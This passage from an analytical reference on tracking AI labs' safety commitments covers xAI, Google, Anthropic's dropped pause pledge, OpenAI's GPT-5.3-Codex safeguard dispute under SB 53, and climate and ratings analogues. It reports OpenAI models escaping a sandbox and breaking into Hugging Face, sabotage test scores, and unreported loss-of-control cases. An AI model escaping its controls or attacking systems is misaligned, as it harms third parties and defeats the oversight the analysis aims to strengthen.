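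It is less clear whether the breach made anyone less safe. Gallagher plausibly argues that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. But the AI Lab Watch post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. If so, xAI clearly broke its promise, but the promise mattered little for safety. A tracker should therefore publish separate judgments of how important a promise is and whether the company kept it.

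Gallagher adds that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit with "an honesty rate of 49%". The limit applies to dishonesty, so Gallagher presumably means a dishonesty rate of 49%, which complies. Taken literally, the quoted figure means the model could have lied 51% of the time, which would be another breach. Even a careful tracker needs a quick and visible way to correct its entries, because an error as small as a missing prefix can reverse a ruling.

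xAI had also finished its framework late. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February, the company planned to release an updated version within three months, and it took six. It has since published renamed versions, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) in December and another edition in June 2026. Neither can change the ruling on Grok Code Fast 1, which depends on the text in force on the day of the release. This is why a tracker has to keep its own dated copies.

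### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's safety framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When The Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" before the launch and that these had confirmed the model was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would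 mean users had access to an unannounced model for a week.

Google's first reply is weak even if it is true, because the promise depends on an increase in performance, and a developer can get one from the same underlying model by letting it work longer on each problem. The increase looks material, although Gallagher's comparison probably exaggerates it, because Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think does less work on each question. The fairest comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think.

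The second reply is better. The passage Gallagher quotes requires Google to evaluate a model, not to publish the results, so Google complied with it if it ran suitable tests before the launch. But outsiders cannot check whether it did, and if the old evaluations were enough, it is unclear why Google ran more. Gallagher's inference about Gemini 3.1 Pro is reasonable, but the timing alone does not prove it.

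On this evidence, a tracker should record no public evidence of compliance rather than a breach. It could then ask Google for the dates and subjects of the extra tests and revise the entry if Google answers. It should also publish the whole exchange, because readers otherwise depend on whichever parts of the company's replies the accuser chose to quote.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the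 company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in an announcement the same day. It said that its capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards that later levels required. On safeguards, it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

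The difficulty of applying the thresholds is a real problem, but Anthropic reports that it dealt with doubtful cases by adding the safeguards anyway, and it could have continued to do so. That some safeguards are impossible is a weaker reason, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Keeping that promise would be hard, but still possible.

The case for the change therefore rests mostly on competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Competition also does not explain why version 3.0 describes the goals in the new Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments", since Anthropic says it plans to pursue them whatever its rivals do.

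Gallagher correctly writes that Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause, but leaves out what Anthropic kept. In version 3.0, the company promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are worse. Outsiders will find these promises hard to test because both depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

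Other promises in version 3.0 are much easier to check. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. It has in effect replaced one very serious promise with several smaller ones that a tracker can verify. A tracker that only counted promises kept would probably give Anthropic a better score after the change than before.

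### Does openly replacing a promise break it?

Anthropic's new version of its policy probably doesn't break the wording of its promises. The company calls the policy a "living document", and it published the new version with reasons. The Seoul pledge also permits publicly explained changes. In the text that *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces, that permission covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to build a model whose risks stay too high. It is harder to judge how much a promise is worth if the company can withdraw it.

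Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has defended the change on grounds of honesty. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the original policy put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous capabilities in question, because admitting to them could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

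Karnofsky's argument is worth taking seriously because a tracker often depends on companies' own tests. If a strict limit leads a company to play down what its models can do, the tracker's hit rate falls. But the pressure to do this arises because the company that would have to pause also decides whether the limit applies. Anthropic could have kept the limit and let outsiders make that decision. Version 3.0 moves slightly in this direction by requiring outside review of some risk reports, but Anthropic's executives still decide whether to go ahead.

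Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that a pledge the company can withdraw at that point gives no assurance. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Axios reports that the AI Safety Index reviewers called the weakening of pause pledges at Anthropic and three other companies "moving the goalposts".

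Anthropic's record suggests that the critics are right about the most expensive cases but wrong to conclude the pledge achieved nothing. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which included systems to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards, and that it could do so at a reasonable cost. It then withdrew the pledge before reaching levels where the safeguards might have cost far more. The pledge seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct while compliance was affordable, which is useful but much less than the company promised.

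We can extend the deterrence model from the start of this reference by letting the company revise its promise openly and lose an amount R. The table uses the careful tracker again, with a hit rate of 0.6, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a loss of $200m for each recorded breach. It shows what each option costs the company when the promise is fairly cheap to keep and when it is very expensive.

| | Keeping it costs $50m | Keeping it costs $150m |
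|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | $70m | $170m |
| Break it and risk detection | $120m | $120m |
| Revise it openly, if R is $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Revise it openly, if R is $100m | $100m | $100m |

If revision costs only $10m, the company revises the promise in both cases, and the tracker's accuracy at catching breaches makes no difference. If revision costs $100m, the company keeps the cheaper promise and openly revises the expensive one. But a higher cost is not always better, because above $120m a company with a very expensive promise would do better to break it and hope nobody noticed.

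A tracker should therefore have a separate ruling, "lapsed", for replaced promises and display it as prominently as a breach. Recording a replaced promise as broken would treat Anthropic, which explained its change, like a company that concealed a violation. Leaving it out would let companies revise their promises with almost no consequence. The entry should show the old and new wording, the company's reasons, and whether the new promise is weaker.

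It should also show how much notice the company gave. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0 itself. A company could make a revisable promise more reassuring by committing to six months' notice, or by applying weaker rules only to models it had not yet begun to train.

### What happened to 1,041 climate targets

Companies have been setting and abandoning climate targets for longer than they have been writing AI safety frameworks, and researchers have tracked what happened to those targets. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 firms with targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, using the firms' own reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental disclosures. It counts a target as disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it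 before 2021 without having met it, and it excludes firms that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Counting only the firms that reported a final result would raise the success rate from 61% of all firms to 88%.

Some firms replaced their 2020 targets with more ambitious ones for later years, so a target's disappearance does not always hide a failure. Finnair, for example, left its 2020 target out of its financial statements that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Readers would need to know how Finnair did on the old target to judge whether to believe the new ones.

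Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to check firms whose targets for total emissions had disappeared, and found that 63.2% would have missed them. If that share applied to all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 202 missed their targets without reporting it. Adding the 88 reported failures gives a total of about 290, so a tracker that relied on firms to report their own failures would have found about 30% of the failures.

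The press covered only three of the 88 reported failures and none of the targets that disappeared. After a failure, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, in the tone of environmental news about the firm, in its environmental ratings or in the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. They tested whether the pandemic or very ambitious targets explained this and concluded that neither did. When firms first announced their targets, by contrast, news coverage became more favourable and environmental ratings rose. Share prices did not respond to the announcements, so investors may never have attached much value to the targets.

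The press covered only three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three firms had admitted them in their own sustainability reports. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by about 4% and 6% relative to expectations from the day before the coverage to ten days after it. Two cases cannot show that the coverage caused the falls, but Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish firms that admit failure more than firms that hide it. The same could happen with AI companies. The evidence against xAI came from its own model card, and a company that never published a MASK score would have avoided that ruling. A tracker can reduce the problem by counting unexplained silence about a promise against the company, and by crediting a company in its entry for reporting its own breach.

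Climate targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms there may face more pressure to meet their targets, which would make dropping a target less damaging than missing it. They also suggest that reports of achieved targets may be less reliable in other countries. If the first explanation is right, stricter scrutiny of broken promises, without similar scrutiny of withdrawn ones, could lead AI companies to withdraw more promises.

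### A public label for dropped commitments

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether companies' emissions targets fit the goals of the Paris Agreement, has tried to make dropping a commitment more visible. A company first commits to set a target and then has 24 months to submit one. Until early 2023, SBTi deleted companies from its public list if they missed the deadline. SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023) explains that it now marks them "Commitment Removed". SBTi describes the label as "a major disincentive" to making commitments without acting on them, but gives no figures to support that.

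The old practice made the list misleading. *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) reconstructed the list's history from monthly copies in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, going back to 2015. Researchers who used only the current list could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years. Because the missing companies had not followed through, their absence would make commitments look more reliable than they were. Trackers of AI commitments should not count on filling such gaps later, since the Wayback Machine might have no copy of a page from the week that matters.

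The label was too broad because SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* applied it both to companies that withdrew and to companies that missed the deadline. More than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever, received it, and Stone asked in *'Commitment removed'* whether they had really dropped their pledges. Some may only have been late. An AI tracker should record withdrawals separately from missed deadlines, because a company that withdraws a promise before its self-imposed deadline has let it lapse rather than broken it.

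SBTi has since moved towards finer distinctions. *Upcoming changes to the SBTi Target Dashboard* (Frerichs, 2026), published in August 2026, announced new status descriptions with reasons attached, starting on 24 September. "Commitment Removed" remains one of three main categories, with more detailed statuses below it. A company can clear the "Commitment Removed" label by submitting a target that SBTi approves. This gives it a reason to return with a target, but the record should still show that it was late.

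### When the scorekeeper rewrites the scores

Trackers can also change their own records. Refinitiv rates companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance and sells the scores to investors. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, downloaded its scores for 2011 to 2017 twice in early 2021, six weeks apart. Between the two downloads, 86% of the scores changed, mostly by small amounts, though Refinitiv altered the underlying data for only 6% of the companies. Refinitiv announced none of the score changes.

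Some of this may have an innocent explanation, because Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks, and correcting one company's data can move many of its competitors up or down. But Berg and colleagues found a pattern that is harder to explain this way when they compared data downloaded in 2018 and 2020, before and after Refinitiv changed its scoring method. Companies with higher environmental and social scores went on to earn higher stock returns in the rewritten data but not in the original. Investors prefer scores that predict returns, so Refinitiv had a commercial reason to welcome the change. Berg and colleagues consider this incentive a plausible cause, but that does not prove anyone adjusted the scores on purpose.

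Refinitiv did announce the change of method. Among other things, it began to give companies zero instead of half a point when they reported nothing on certain measures, and it applied the new rule to past years. An AI tracker could easily do the same. If it began treating silence more strictly in 2027 and recalculated its old scores, a company could appear to have broken promises in 2025 that the tracker had not faulted at the time. The tracker should keep the old scores as published and show any recalculated ones beside them, with the date and the reason. It should also judge each promise separately instead of ranking companies by percentile, so that correcting one company's entry doesn't change the others.

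Anthropic's list of past policies is a good model for making edits visible. Anthropic keeps old versions online and links most of the recent ones to a redline, a copy with every change marked. The list shows no redline for version 3.0, which removed the pledge to pause, although Anthropic summarises changes between versions in a changelog. A tracker that keeps its own copies can produce the missing redline, and it should also publish redlines of its own rulings. In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling access to its scores as they had stood on earlier dates, possibly in response to a draft of Berg and colleagues' paper. A public tracker should provide this kind of history for free, as dated files that anyone can download and compare.

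## A disputed breach: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring a requirement in its own safety framework, and OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply. Both relied on the same version of the framework, which shows that people can disagree about what a commitment requires even when its text has not changed. The dispute could also have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their frameworks since January.

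### The rating and the missing safeguards

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can carry out long tasks. In its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the rating as a precaution. It could not rule out the capability because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks. Sam Altman was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

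A High rating in cybersecurity requires several safeguards, including some against outsiders who might steal or misuse the model and others against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who supervise it. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI answered that it needed them only for models with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

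OpenAI had already given this interpretation in a note in the system card. The table shows the note beside the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Where | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Framework, column on safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework, column on risks | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
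| System card | The safeguards are "needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" |

The system card also described the framework's wording as "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Fortune revised the story the same day, changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, moving the company's denial higher up, and clarifying that OpenAI had written its note to explain wording it considered ambiguous. The changes were fairer to OpenAI and did not alter the accusation or the evidence. A tracker can be fair from the start by printing a company's reply next to the ruling. Fortune's notice of the changes does not quote the old headline, so later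 readers cannot judge how misleading it was.

### Which reading fits the text better?

OpenAI's reading has some support. The column on risks mentions misalignment only together with long-range autonomy, and under the framework, staff are supposed to work out how a risk could arise before choosing safeguards. A safeguard against a model acting alone for long periods seems pointless if the model can't do that. The heading of the safeguards column also calls its entries "guidelines".

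But the line about misalignment safeguards already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added autonomy to it. A separate table in the framework also lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response for any model that has long-range autonomy and is rated High or Critical in any category. If the cybersecurity safeguard also depended on autonomy, it would largely repeat that entry. OpenAI could reply that the table lists only "potential" responses, and that the cybersecurity line makes one of them a requirement.

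An appendix to the framework is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that a model's misalignment risk is low enough. One is that human and AI overseers would catch harmful actions. Another is that the model lacks autonomous capability, for which OpenAI proposes long-range autonomy evaluations as evidence. A lack of autonomy is therefore something OpenAI has to demonstrate to meet the requirement, rather than a reason the requirement doesn't apply.

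This makes the two readings more similar than the February argument suggested. Under both, a model that lacks long-range autonomy needs no further safeguards against misalignment. They differ over the burden of proof. Under The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must show by testing that the model lacks this autonomy, while under OpenAI's reading, it need not do anything until the model turns out to have it.

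OpenAI could not have met that burden. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts agreed. But a model could have an ability without demonstrating it on tests that do not measure it well.

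Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI failed even on its own reading. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out. By the same rule, in his view, it should have assumed the model had long-range autonomy until it had a test that could rule this out. This is the best argument against OpenAI because it does not depend on any particular reading of the table. But the framework does not apply that rule to autonomy, so the argument is stronger evidence of inconsistency than of a breach.

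The evidence on autonomy is mixed. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that a US government testing centre saw GPT-5.3-Codex make new findings on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to cause severe harm without human direction, including by deceiving people where necessary, which is different from working for a long time on a task that a tester has set.

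Outside readers mostly sided with The Midas Project. Mowshowitz found the wording unambiguous, as did another outside critic, Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. But all three already knew about the dispute. ailabwatch's post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is better evidence because it was written in 2025, before the dispute. It concluded that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but a footnote added that the safeguards might apply only alongside long-range autonomy, and that this was "not clear".

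The Midas Project's reading is therefore the better one, but OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity, which a careful and rather hostile reader had noticed about ten months earlier.

### Meaning, facts and importance

Arguments about whether a company broke a promise usually mix up what the text means, what the company did, and whether the difference matters. In this case, the two sides argued mostly about what the text means.

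| Question | Position in February 2026 | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the text require? | Disputed | Drafts and internal guidance from before the release; the opinions of readers who do not know about the dispute |
| What did OpenAI do? | Its monitoring fell short by its own account; the model's autonomy was disputed | The full internal safeguards documents; autonomy tests by outsiders; figures on internal use |
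| Does the difference matter? | Hardly discussed | Tests of how the model behaves unsupervised, and of whether the missing safeguards would have caught bad behaviour |

OpenAI monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop a harmful action as it happened. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It could have tried to meet the requirement another way, for instance by arguing that the model was well aligned. It did say that monitoring suggested a "low propensity for misalignment", but it never published a full case that this was enough.

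OpenAI also did not say whether its internal deployment was "large-scale", a term the framework leaves undefined. It does not seem to have argued that the deployment fell short of that scale, and this would have been a weak defence because its engineers had used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training. OpenAI did not argue that the safeguards were unnecessary because the High rating was only a precaution. That argument would have contradicted its statement that the rating activated "the associated safeguards".

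It is harder to say whether the gap made anyone less safe. Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, found that it had low rates of covert deception but was better at sabotage than earlier models. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tests, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. If the model was capable of sabotage but not inclined to it, the missing safeguards probably did no harm, but such safeguards are meant for cases where the company has misjudged the model's inclinations.

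### Ways to settle an ambiguous promise

A tracker could try to settle the meaning by asking OpenAI, which knows best what it intended. A tracker that ignores OpenAI's intent will sometimes record a drafting error as a breach. But a company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong reason to favor the more convenient reading, so its explanation deserves weight if a document from before the problem arose supports it. OpenAI's note appeared on the day of the release, before the public accusation but after the company knew what the stricter reading would require. Drafts from early 2025 that made autonomy a condition would be much stronger evidence.

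A tracker can instead ask what a reasonable reader would have understood. This suits a public promise, since the public relied on the published words and never saw the drafts. A tracker can test this with little effort by removing the company's name from the passage and giving it to ten people who know the field but have not heard of the dispute. If nine of them read it the same way, the company can hardly call the wording ambiguous, whereas a six-to-four split would show that it is.

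Courts also read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, a rule known as *contra proferentem*. They apply it most readily to insurance policies and other standard forms that the customer had no chance to negotiate. A safety framework resembles these forms because the company writes it alone and can fix unclear wording at any time. The rule would give companies a reason to write clearly. But it would also increase the false-alarm rate, especially for the companies that publish the most detail, because they give critics more sentences to dispute than a company that promises only to "manage risks responsibly".

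The most sensible order is to start with how a reasonable reader would understand the text, then accept the company's intention where dated evidence supports it, and interpret the text against the company only if real doubt remains and the company had a fair chance to remove it. OpenAI had that chance because, even if the rules were unclear, as The Midas Project argued, it could have clarified them before the release.

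A tracker could also record the promise as broken on the ordinary reading, with no public evidence of compliance on OpenAI's reading. That is more accurate than "broken" or "disputed" alone, and it shows OpenAI that a proper autonomy test could improve the second finding.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues from a close analysis of the document that it binds OpenAI to nothing. The framework's decision-making rules partly support this view. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, makes the final decision, may accept any remaining risk, and can act without the group. The board can reverse a decision. If this discretion overrides every requirement, a tracker should mark the whole framework as untestable. It is fairer, though, to hold OpenAI to the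 specific requirements, because the company calls its rules commitments and uses the word "require" throughout. OpenAI could then argue that leadership made an exception, though it did not do so in February.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties apply to AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500m, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1bn in property damage. They must follow the framework and must not make misleading statements about whether they do. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, add that the law requires reports of serious safety incidents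 and strengthens whistleblower protections.

The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Nolan that it requires little more than adopting a "voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Companies may also change their plans. Johnston therefore considered the alleged violation "especially embarrassing", because OpenAI could have avoided it by editing the framework before the release.

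The state attorney general enforces SB 53. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730bn. In the deterrence model, with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a $1m loss deters a breach only if the breach saves less than $500,000. Ten maximum fines would raise that threshold only to $5m. Mowshowitz wrote that avoiding fines of this size would not be worth delaying the release by a single day.

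The law probably deters more through publicity. "OpenAI broke the law" is much easier to explain to a customer or a legislator than a dispute over two columns of a table, and Mowshowitz considers this the law's main advantage. But he also sees it as a drawback that the law exposed OpenAI to punishment for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it, when a company with a weaker framework or a less candid system card would have been safer.

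A tracker also cannot rely on SB 53 to reveal incidents. Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but they do not have to tell the public. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report this because the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

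In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before, to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them, though he accepted they might be necessary anyway. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed. Without such a statement, a tracker should record the request as a proposal.

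### Complying with a thinner document

Companies choose what goes into the framework that SB 53 enforces, so they can leave out their most demanding promises. According to Gallagher, Anthropic did this just before the law took effect by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The law therefore did not enforce the policy's detailed promises. The compliance document defines levels of risk but, by Gallagher's account, attaches no binding safeguards to them.

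This is a reasonable legal precaution. A company that makes every ambition enforceable takes on a risk that its competitors avoid, and it may respond by publishing fewer ambitions. Gallagher also reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that the law's flexibility may be a strength, because AI is changing too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards. But an auditor who found that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would learn almost nothing about whether it had kept its more important promises.

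OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1bn in damage, the same figures as in SB 53. The Preparedness Framework's bar for "severe harm" is much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI had a good reason to write a separate document for the law, but doing so makes the legal status of the Preparedness Framework less certain. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment "rather than a legal requirement".

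A tracker should name the document that contains each promise and state whether the promise is legally enforceable. It should judge voluntary promises by the same standard as enforceable ones, so that a promise stays in the public record even if a developer moves it out of a legal document. With GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI could have broken its promise without violating SB 53.

### The argument over the "Critical" threshold

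The Hugging Face incident revived the dispute and added a more serious one. At the framework's Critical level, OpenAI pledges to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several experts who thought that the models involved had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but promised a technical report after a review.

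A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. The first is to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, an ability OpenAI later reported in Astra. The framework specifies flaws "of all severity levels". The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Johnston thought that the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not cover all severity levels, which matters only for the first route. Critics have a better case on the second, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, though OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was new or the target well protected.

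In August, before its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI said the model had reached a critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were ready. This suggests the pledge had some effect. A tracker would still need to record which work stopped and when, because pausing "some internal work" may be less than halting development. Judging whether the company should have stopped sooner would also require OpenAI's rating of the models in the July incident and the date of that rating.

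The incident also weakened the defence OpenAI gave in February. The company had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, High in cybersecurity, and the models reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. If he is right about the autonomy, OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading, at least from the time it learned what the models could do. The remaining question would then be what safeguards it had in place. The incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had the same autonomy in February.

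### California's lawsuit and other legal routes

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit company, over the July incident. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the legal grounds as the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns harm to rights that a community shares. Neither claim seeks penalties directly under SB 53. The case is at an early stage in San Francisco Superior Court, and Bonta's allegations remain unproven.

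*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other companies may have the same problem, but that does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about it.

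Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. This is far below SB 53's maximum of $1m, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it found one violation for each of a million misled users, the penalty could reach $2.5bn per defendant.

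A tracker that relies on companies' own disclosures could miss many incidents. The complaint, as Xinhua reports it, alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of AI agents in tests but had made only 27 public. If both figures count the same kind of incident, outsiders knew of at most a third of them. A tracker can't demand documents as investigators can, so it should reopen old rulings when a case like this produces new evidence.

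The track record should not present the outcome of the case as a ruling on OpenAI's promises. A court could find that OpenAI created a public nuisance without deciding whether the company had followed its framework. It could also reject the claims even if OpenAI had broken a promise, for example because nobody was misled. If the two sides settle, the court may never decide what the promises meant.

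Under federal law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive commercial claims. It must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it matters to their decisions, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. This is close to the reasonable-reader test, so a private intention like the one OpenAI described in February would be a weak defence. The FTC might find it harder to show that customers choosing a coding tool cared about safeguards on OpenAI's internal use of the model.

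Investors can also sue a company, private or listed, over false statements that matter to the value of its shares. In a typical fraud claim, they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money by relying on it. A company that sincerely promised to pause does not commit fraud merely by changing its mind later. A statement about the present is riskier, because it can be false when the company makes it. OpenAI's spokesperson made one in February, telling Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A tracker should save such statements with their dates and keep them separate from the promises they describe.

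## Online marketplaces: what buyer and seller ratings teach

Hardly anyone would go to court over a $15 lot of old postcards, so online marketplaces needed another way to make sellers keep their word. The auction site eBay introduced public ratings in February 1996, a few months after its first auction. Economists have studied the ratings closely since, partly because eBay's repeated rule changes let them compare behaviour before and after each one.

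### How ratings keep strangers honest

On eBay the buyer usually pays before the seller ships, so the buyer takes most of the risk. After a sale each side can rate the other as positive, neutral or negative and add a line of comment. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) explains that eBay showed on each of a seller's listings the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively.

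A seller who cheats one buyer gains once, but every later buyer can see the rating. If buyers pay more to sellers with good records, cheating puts that extra income at risk. On eBay, the loss in the deterrence formula is this extra income, and sellers can lose it without anyone imposing a penalty.

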